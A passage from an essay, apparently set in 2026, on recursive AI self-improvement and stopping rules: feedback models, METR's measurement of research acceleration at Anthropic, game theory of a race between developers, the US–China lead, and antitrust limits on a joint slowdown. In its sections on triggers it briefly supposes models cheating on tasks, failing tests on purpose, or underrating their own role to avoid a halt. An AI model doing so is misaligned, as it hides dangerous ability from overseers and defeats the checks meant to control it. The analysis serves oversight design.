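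Progress could also come in a burst that ends by itself. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that part 100 times as efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", especially in work that is easy to check. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that systems trained on their own output do well at code and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and worse elsewhere. Such a spurt could still be dangerous, because software can also check whether a cyberattack succeeded.

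Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that, because of these frictions, progress will in hindsight look closer to a straight line than an exponential. Models would become central to AI development, but more agents would bring more repetition and waste. This prediction is a reasonable guess about the long run, since growth in any finite system eventually slows. But as Genewein and colleagues point out, nobody knows at what point the frictions will take hold in automated AI research, and a stopping rule has to work before then.

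### Whether the process already sustains itself

The return *r* describes what happens when AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, a better model adds less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating today if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

return on research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms > 1.

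They estimate the return at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points. The middle term, the proportional increase in research effort from each additional index point, must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

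The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people judging their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. But the 15 percent requirement is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of training, grows tenfold a year. The return on research would then be about 2.1, and the requirement would fall to 7 percent:

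| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain required per point | Estimated gain, if AI makes staff 4 times as productive | Estimated gain, if it makes them twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| Tenfold | 7% | 9% | 4% |

If the higher figure is right for both inputs, the process would already sustain itself. That combination is probably too generous. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

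The estimate is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If productivity had doubled over just the last 4 of the 16 points, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point. The data also predate the summer of 2026, when Amodei says progress became drastically faster. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but this doesn't settle the question, because AI companies were also adding staff and chips.

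Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate is modest evidence that a runaway had not begun by the spring of 2026, and much weaker evidence about 2027.

### Why others expect an explosion

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as automation advances quickly enough.

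The result is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which covers how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the research. The simulation covers what happens after they stop. The economist Basil Halperin worked on both papers. For a stopping rule, the disagreement that matters is how soon AI will take over the rest of the research. If Ord is right about generation times, "infinite" should be read as a sign that growth becomes extremely fast and the model breaks down.

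An earlier model of Davidson's estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, his median was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent chance of it taking between 0.8 and 12.5 years. A government could probably pass a law and build an agency in twelve years, but it could do little more than use its existing powers in under ten months.

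In his 2023 talk, Davidson suggested that software progress might become ten times as fast once AI could do all the research, even if diminishing returns soon slowed it down. Training efficiency was then improving about 2.5-fold a year, so fitting ten years of progress into one would multiply it by about 10,000. He compared this to going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4 in a year. The tenfold figure was his judgement of what was possible, and he stressed that nobody knew how much a sudden abundance of AI researchers would help.

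Forecasters have considered a smaller speed-up unlikely. In an August 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Both groups have underestimated AI progress before. Even 8 percent is a high probability for a speed-up that could leave people unable to check new models.

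### How acceleration could begin unnoticed

The start of a self-sustaining process may not look like anything special. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the process with a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic:

*R* = share of the gain that reaches the next model × gain in research productivity ÷ rate at which progress gets harder.

The gain here is what better AI could add to research if none of it were lost in testing, approval and training. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if *R* is above 1, but its effect fades if *R* is below 1.

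In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* each time round the loop. If *R* is 1.1 and the loop takes six months, the effect needs at least three and a half years to double, which would look like ordinary progress. If *R* is 4 instead, the effect can double in three months. Progress can also be very fast while *R* is below 1, because a company can buy more chips and hire more people. So you can't reliably tell from the pace of progress whether the process feeds on itself.

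Burtsev's scenarios aren't forecasts, because they use assumed values where nobody has measured the real ones. With weak amplification, AI takes almost 12 years to go from an assumed human-level threshold to an assumed superhuman one, and *R* falls back below 1 before AI reaches the human-level threshold. With the strongest amplification, going from one threshold to the other takes less than six months. The time available for a stop therefore depends heavily on the strength of amplification, which companies don't yet report.

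Under the model, testing each company separately could also miss the danger. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published research and shared tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined *R* is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

### Which rules leave enough time

A threshold rule can work when acceleration is moderate. Suppose again that the developer must halt at a research speed-up of 8, when model C arrives, and takes two months to react. Model D arrives 3.8 months after C if *r* is 1.5 and 3 months after C if *r* is 2, so the halt comes in time in both cases, unlike in the accelerating version.

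An incident rule improves in the same way. With an *r* of 2, an incident with model C at month 10.2 leads to a stop at month 12.2, a month before D. If B and C again each have a 50 percent chance of a visible incident, the rule stops the developer before D in 75 percent of cases instead of 50.

A late threshold remains dangerous even with moderate acceleration. If *r* is 2 and the rule applies only to model E, the next model arrives after a month and a half, so a two-month reaction is again too late to stop it. The exception is a process with a long minimum generation time. If every model took at least three months, a two-month reaction would always be fast enough to prevent the next one.

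If acceleration is fast, people have to stop before the threshold, either immediately or based on a forecast, or already have a speed limit in place. A waiting period adds the kind of delay that rules out infinite progress in Ord's analysis, and it slows amplification in Burtsev's model. But it doesn't change *R*, and in the simplest form of the model neither does a cap on research computing. Either rule would slow a self-reinforcing process without ending the self-reinforcement.

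To bring *R* below 1, a rule would have to reduce how much AI's improvements add to the next round of research, for example by requiring human review. If *R* is 1.2 when 80 percent of the potential gain reaches the next model, it falls to 0.9 when careful review lets only 60 percent through. Review would also reject or delay some useful and harmless improvements, which would be a loss to the developer.

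Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. A regulator could then see when the gap between models was approaching the government's reaction time and use that as a trigger. Suppose the regulator orders a halt as soon as a gap falls below four months. With an *r* of 2, it gives the order when D arrives at month 13.2, and the halt takes effect a few days before E arrives. In the accelerating version, it gives the order at month 9, and the halt takes effect two weeks after D arrives.

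## Whether the trigger can be measured in time

A regulator could calculate the gaps between models from their dates, if companies reported their internal dates honestly. Most other triggers depend on quantities that are harder to measure, especially the research speed-up. Outsiders who tried to estimate it at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 spent eleven weeks and did not all agree.

### Shares of code and of research

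Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic is easy to measure, but it tells a regulator little about how fast research is moving. The share is already above 80 percent, so it can rise by less than 20 percentage points, however fast research becomes. It also rises when AI writes long-winded code, or code nobody would otherwise have written.

The amount of code is slightly more informative. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code merged per day at Anthropic to estimate how much more each researcher could be getting done. In every standard economic model he tried, the gain from coding agents alone was more than twofold. But he assumed that each line was as good and as concise as one written before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

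Anthropic's automation index is a better candidate for the trigger because it covers research as a whole. But Anthropic's own models rate the tasks, so a new rating model could move the index even if nobody at the company worked differently. A model could also underrate its own role to avoid a halt.

Even an accurate index would leave the research speed-up very uncertain. If the 26 percent of research that Claude led in August took no time and everything else took as long as before, progress would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also did large chunks of most other tasks. If it made 90 percent of all the work ten times as fast, progress would be 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09) = 5.3 times as fast. Both cases fit the published index, so a rule that acts when Claude leads half of the research could take effect at very different rates of progress.

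### Time horizons and other tests

Outsiders can measure a time horizon if they have access to the model, but the result depends heavily on the success rate they choose. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 percent. That model would have triggered a rule that halts development at four hours only if the rule used the 50 percent rate.

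The measurement also gets worse as models improve, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counts 170 tasks in an earlier version of the suite. People need 30 seconds or less for 66 of them, and only seven come from a set whose tasks all take at least eight hours. Suppose a rule triggers when a model completes at least four of seven long tasks. A model that can do 70 percent of such tasks would fail to trigger it about one time in eight, and a model that can do only 30 percent would trigger it equally often.

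Cheating adds a larger error. METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Neither way of scoring is obviously right, because a model that cheated on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly.

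Companies' own tests have a similar ceiling. On the forum LessWrong, wunan describes a system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) in which Anthropic found all its tests of AI research ability close to saturation. Once models get nearly everything right, a test can't distinguish a model just past the threshold from one far beyond it.

Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A model could then fail on purpose to stay below a threshold, and testers might miss a dangerous ability. It could also behave better in tests than in real use. Longer tests don't solve this, and may give the model more time to notice. Measuring AI's effect on real research avoids part of the problem, because people can compare results without testing the model.

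### Asking researchers how much faster they work

The cleanest way to measure the effect of AI on real work is to choose at random which tasks people may use it for. METR ran such an experiment with software developers in early 2025. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster.

METR started a second study that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, paid $50 an hour. By February 2026 it considered the results unreliable because developers were declining to work without AI. The true speed-up could be much higher among the people and tasks that had dropped out (METR, 2026). The experiment stopped giving reliable results as AI became useful, so it would be a poor trigger for a later threshold.

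Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In October, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls and estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It had already criticised an Anthropic survey from February for its small sample and its framing, and METR (2026) also found that the company had counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

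### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models themselves improved. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

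The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's score grew before and after October 2025, and found that growth since then has been 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval leaves out some important sources of error. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

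The result also depends on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October and strengthen the case that the trend has changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that with only the public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. An outside agency that watched only product launches would have had much less reason to act.

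Toby Ord makes a version of this argument even with the newer models included. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which could explain a one-off jump. After allowing for that, he gets an acceleration of about 1.4. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls this the strongest objection she has seen. She also reports safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the benchmark trend was only the part of the evidence Anthropic left unredacted. METR found the redacted evidence more informative, but nobody outside can judge how far it answers Ord's objection.

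METR also got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

"Twice the earlier rate" may also mean something different depending on which earlier period is chosen. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had already sped up when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Those models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as before, though Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate from the data.

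Overall, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually grade, and may overstate progress on messier work.

### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This is consistent with METR's finding, because METR's figure of 2 is the total acceleration from all causes. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October.

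These figures give a rough estimate of how much AI has sped up research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since AI was already helping a little before October 2025. So Anthropic could have been right that AI had not doubled the pace, even if the pace had doubled overall.

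Newer data also explain part of the difference. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that it was plausible the company did exceed that factor, and METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),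 METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Even a figure of 2 leaves open how much faster the researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that they must be working far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

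1. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't speed up, then progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Researchers must therefore work 4 to 9 times as fast.
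3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace now may take a labour speed-up of about 10.

The answer is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak support because the formula is assumed and the staff figure comes from an emoji poll. The answer depends mostly on the square root in the second step. If labour mattered more than experiments, the same progress would need a smaller speed-up.

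People could describe all of the following as "how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic":

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 | Staff's own estimate of their productivity with the best internal model |
| About 10 | Labour speed-up that Cotra thinks a doubled pace requires |
| 8 | Code merged per day, compared with earlier years |
| About 2 | METR's estimate of the pace of improvement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
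| About 1.7 | That pace compared with today's pace without AI, if METR's 80 percent is right |
| 1.4 | Change in the benchmark trend on Ord's reading, or with all developers' models included |

A rule to halt at a speed-up of 5 would already apply on the first three measures but be far from applying on the others. The wording of the threshold also matters, as Anthropic's shows. It requires progress to be both twice the pace expected without significant AI help and twice the fastest extended pace from before AI helped much. The figure of 1.67 would miss the first condition, while METR's figure roughly meets the second.

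Cotra thinks the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing the company admitted crossing it, based on the current pace and its expectations for its next models. In that filing, Anthropic committed only to evaluating the implications.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who arrives after a company has published its own account will usually be too late to measure the trigger in time. Amodei's plan includes embedded evaluators with employee-like access, who could follow the work as it happens. Anthropic has let some in, and OpenAI has agreements with four firms.

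METR's assessment was a separate project, according to a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But it is the best available guide to what such access can achieve. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and internal documents about autonomous research. It had no access to the unreleased models and didn't ask to try them. Anthropic turned down a few requests and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews.

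METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided what it could publish and removed most of the evidence that mattered from a full report of about 100 pages. McCandlish argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason justifies keeping the details from the public, because a report meant to help slow the process shouldn't explain how to speed it up, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a government. Evaluators could give a regulator the full report in confidence and publish only the estimate, its error range and whether the threshold has been crossed.

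More access won't settle every dispute, because even an evaluator with an employee's access has to estimate how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. METR's team disagreed among themselves, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher thought hiring was probably the largest factor. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project, and it had little confidence in its latest view.

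METR is also only partly independent. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and for free use of their models. A company that dislikes a finding can decline to invite the evaluators back, unless a law or contract prevents it. METR had no power to order Anthropic to do anything, whatever it found.

### What a usable trigger would need

People have to agree on the trigger before anyone measures it. They need to name the quantity, the period it is compared with and the models that count, including internal models from the day staff can use them. They also need to decide how to handle uncertainty in the measurement. METR's central estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold is a doubling, a rule that triggers whenever evaluators can't rule one out would trigger, but a rule that uses the central estimate or requires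 near certainty would not.

Suppose each estimate of the research speed-up in the numerical example can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, roughly the range METR allowed around its figure of 2. The estimate for model C, whose true speed-up is 8, could then fall anywhere from 5.3 to 12. To be sure of catching C, the developer would have to halt at any estimate of 5.3 or higher. But the estimate for model B, whose true speed-up is 4, could be as high as 6 and cause a false alarm. Because each model has twice the speed-up of the one before, the two ranges stop overlapping only if the error is smaller than a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

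The measurement also has to be fast:

time to measure + reaction time < time to the next model.

METR published its findings 85 days (2.8 months) after it started. If evaluators began when C arrived in the accelerating version, they would report at month 11.8, after model E. In the steady version they would report at month 14.8, leaving just over three months to prevent D. To prevent D in the accelerating version, evaluators would already have to be inside the company with up-to-date data. If they could report within two weeks and the developer could halt within another three, the stop would take effect about a week before D.

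Outsiders should take the measurement, because the company loses money if the trigger goes off, as the two versions of Anthropic's August report illustrate. They should also use several measures at once, which would make the trigger harder to game. A company can easily change its share of AI-written code, and a model might fail a test on purpose, but it would be harder to lower both the code share and the test score while also hiding a faster succession of internal models. Evaluators could keep some tests private, decide beforehand how to score cheating, and check the results against randomly chosen research projects.

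A company could still withhold the evidence that would trigger a halt. The rule could remove the incentive to do so by treating missing evidence as a crossed threshold. If Anthropic refused a request for its internal benchmark scores, for example, it would have to halt until it supplied them.

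## Whether one actor's stop works while others continue

A stopping rule halts only the developers who follow it, even if evaluators can measure its trigger in time. A rival who carries on may cross the same threshold a few months later, perhaps with less care. The benefit of stopping alone depends on how long the rival takes to reach the threshold, and on whether two dangerous projects are much worse than one.

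### A game with two developers

People often call the race to RSI a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither continued. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies in July, but some people at the FAR.AI event thought it inaccurate. Conitzer tests the comparison with a simple game in which a developer who starts RSI gains a benefit of 1, and each RSI process does an expected harm of *r* to each developer.

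Suppose the harms add up, so that two processes do a harm of 2*r* to each developer. Starting RSI then changes a developer's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other one does, so both start if *r* is below 1. Each ends up with 1 − 2*r*. If *r* is above 1/2, that is worse than the 0 they would get by both refraining. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore holds only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. These are the results for an *r* of 3/4, with Developer 1's first:

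| | Developer 2 starts | Developer 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 starts | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| Developer 1 refrains | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

If *r* is 1/4, both start and both gain 1/2, so neither has reason to regret starting. If *r* is 3/2, a developer loses more than it gains by starting, even when the other has already started, so neither starts and they don't need an agreement.

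The game changes if a second process adds no harm. RSI might, for example, either always end humanity or never do so, however many developers try it. These are the results for an *r* of 3/2:

| | Developer 2 starts | Developer 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 starts | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| Developer 1 refrains | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Here neither developer wants to be the only one to start. But once one has started, the other faces the harm anyway and might as well take the benefit. The situation is therefore stable whether both refrain or both proceed. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

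Conitzer prefers to compare the actors to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house burns down, the other loses it too, even after sitting in the dark. He suspects that people would get into this position only through habit, as when tenants who have always lit small candles keep lighting candles when the shop has only dangerously large ones.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two extremes. The same arithmetic gives the outcome if a second process adds half as much harm as the first:

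| Outcome | Second process adds full harm | Adds half | Adds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start and both gain | *r* below 1/2 | below 2/3 | below 1 |
| Both start and both lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 1/2 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | never |
| Both starting and both refraining are stable (Stag Hunt) | never | 1 to 2 | above 1 |
| Neither starts | above 1 | above 2 | never |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma each developer gains by cheating, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. A developer in a Stag Hunt will refrain if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If a second process adds no harm, refraining is the better choice when the chance that the rival refrains is above 1/*r*, which is two in three when *r* is 3/2 and one in ten when *r* is 10. So developers who take the danger very seriously need little assurance that their rivals will refrain.

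The model assumes both developers agree on *r*. If Developer 1 believes it is 1/4 and Developer 2 believes it is 3/2, Developer 1 starts anyway. Developer 2 then refrains if the harms from the two developers add together, and joins in if they don't. Persuading a rival that RSI is dangerous may therefore matter as much as any treaty.

The model also has no separate penalty for falling behind. Suppose the harms add up, *r* is 3/2, and a developer loses a further 1 if only its rival has RSI. Refraining alone now gives −5/2, while joining in gives −2, so a case where neither developer would have started becomes a Stag Hunt. Real developers can also watch each other and change course, whereas those in the model choose only once. Conitzer also doubts that anyone understands the risks of RSI well enough to put a number on *r*.

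### How far behind the rivals are

American AI companies are close to each other in progress, so a company that stops alone soon loses its lead. 80,000 Hours estimates that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would end up about a month ahead. A competitor whose AI did all the research could do several months' worth in that time. In the numerical example, a developer that pauses for a month forgoes 2 months of human-speed research with model A and 16 months with model D.

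The lead over China is longer. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers 6–7 months behind, and estimates that they would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The first estimate draws mainly on Epoch AI, which dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the first estimate, because American companies often use their best models internally for a while before releasing them.

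The longer estimate builds on one from IFP. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. If capability grows with computing power as it has in the past, the American labs should have a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese labs recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. The evidence is scarce, and IFP relies partly on experiments that DeepSeek published. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs recover a little more than half by following, because they can also wait for training data to get cheaper, copy methods that others have proven, or steal models.

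Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts China's lag at three to six months. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, thinks the lag could almost double without distillation. This is only weak confirmation, because Khan also co-wrote IFP's policy recommendations.

China's lag in AI may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could reach nine months as American companies tighten their defences and the US government closes loopholes in chip rental. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects distillers to find workarounds.

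### What an American slowdown would do to the lead

ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a cap on research computing would shorten the lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each halving of American computing power should shorten the lead by about 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months.

Suppose every American company cut the share of its computing used for capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent, as in Dean and Larsen's example. That 3.3-fold cut would shorten the 13-month American lead by about 5.6 months, to 7.4. If Chinese labs still gained 6.5 months by following, the lead would shrink to less than a month. If they closed half the remaining gap, as IFP thinks they do now, the lead would be almost four months. Half seems more plausible, because a lab that has nearly caught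 up has little left to copy.

If American labs halted completely, they would eventually lose their lead. Chinese labs would need at least 6 or 7 months to reach the level at which the Americans stopped, and up to 13 or 14 if they progressed more slowly with nothing new to copy.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes companies wait longer before releasing finished models. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese labs would also wait six months longer for something to copy, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. But this would not slow recursive self-improvement inside the companies. A long waiting period before internal use could narrow the gap, because it encourages companies to release models sooner.

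These estimates describe AI in general, and the lead may be smaller in the skills that matter for RSI. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese labs have copied most from American coding agents and are closest to the frontier in coding. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and most of the tools it uses. The calculation also assumes that the old relationship between computing power and progress still holds. It might not if a Chinese lab automated its research while American labs held back.

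Chinese labs could also learn to do without American models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying could help a company catch up with its rivals but rarely overtake them. A long American halt would give other Chinese labs the same reason to stop distilling.

People who oppose any slowdown interpret the same lead differently. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that America is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. On another index in late 2026, the best American model scores 65 and the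 best Chinese one 47. Scores on different tests can't show how many months of its lead America would lose in a slowdown, so Epoch AI's comparison over time is more useful here.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and wants them to widen their lead first. But they may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. The researcher Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Unless someone sets a figure in advance, "get ahead first" can postpone a slowdown indefinitely.

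### What companies may agree among themselves

A joint stop by the American companies would prevent them from overtaking each other, but it may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn a bare agreement between rivals to restrict output, whatever its purpose, but weigh the benefits and harms of a restriction that is part of a legitimate joint project. Companies would therefore be legally safer if they invested in safety research together and each set its own timetable, but then none of them would have promised to slow down.

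The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a proposed class action that subscribers to AI services filed against the four companies in September. The plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated largely in public on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with it. They don't object to a company slowing down alone. In a Stag Hunt, rivals need to tell each other that they will hold back if the others do, and companies will be slower to say so if it can get them sued.

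AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had already tried to provide one, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Antitrust officials have been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, saying regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work, and has offered to meet any lab with a concern. A 2014 policy statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI.

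Lawyers disagree about whether antitrust law allows AI labs to agree to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports the view of David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is legal. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that antitrust economists look first at whether output falls, whatever the companies intended. He thinks the labs should have stressed common safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. The question was still open on November 17, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needs special protection.

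A broad exemption could let AI companies agree on a low standard of safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for a similar agreement, in which they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A narrow exemption, limited to published rules that an outside body checks, would reduce that risk.

Altman says the companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to begin safety work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He is probably right about shared tests and outside evaluators, but a private agreement on when to halt is much riskier legally.

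### What a national law could order

Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, because each company would then be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. A law would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary slowdown. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that a voluntary slowdown was impossible, partly because Musk would never join. Musk has since endorsed Amodei's essay, but the endorsement doesn't commit him to slowing down.

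Anthropic's draft bill would allow only a narrow kind of stop. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model's release or use. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

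These conditions protect companies from arbitrary orders. But fast RSI alone doesn't meet them, so the government would have to wait until a particular model posed one of the listed dangers. Waiting for a judge would then delay the response further.

### The employees' letter and the US–China dialogue

No American law binds a Chinese developer. In July, employees of the leading AI companies addressed this in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after its release, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

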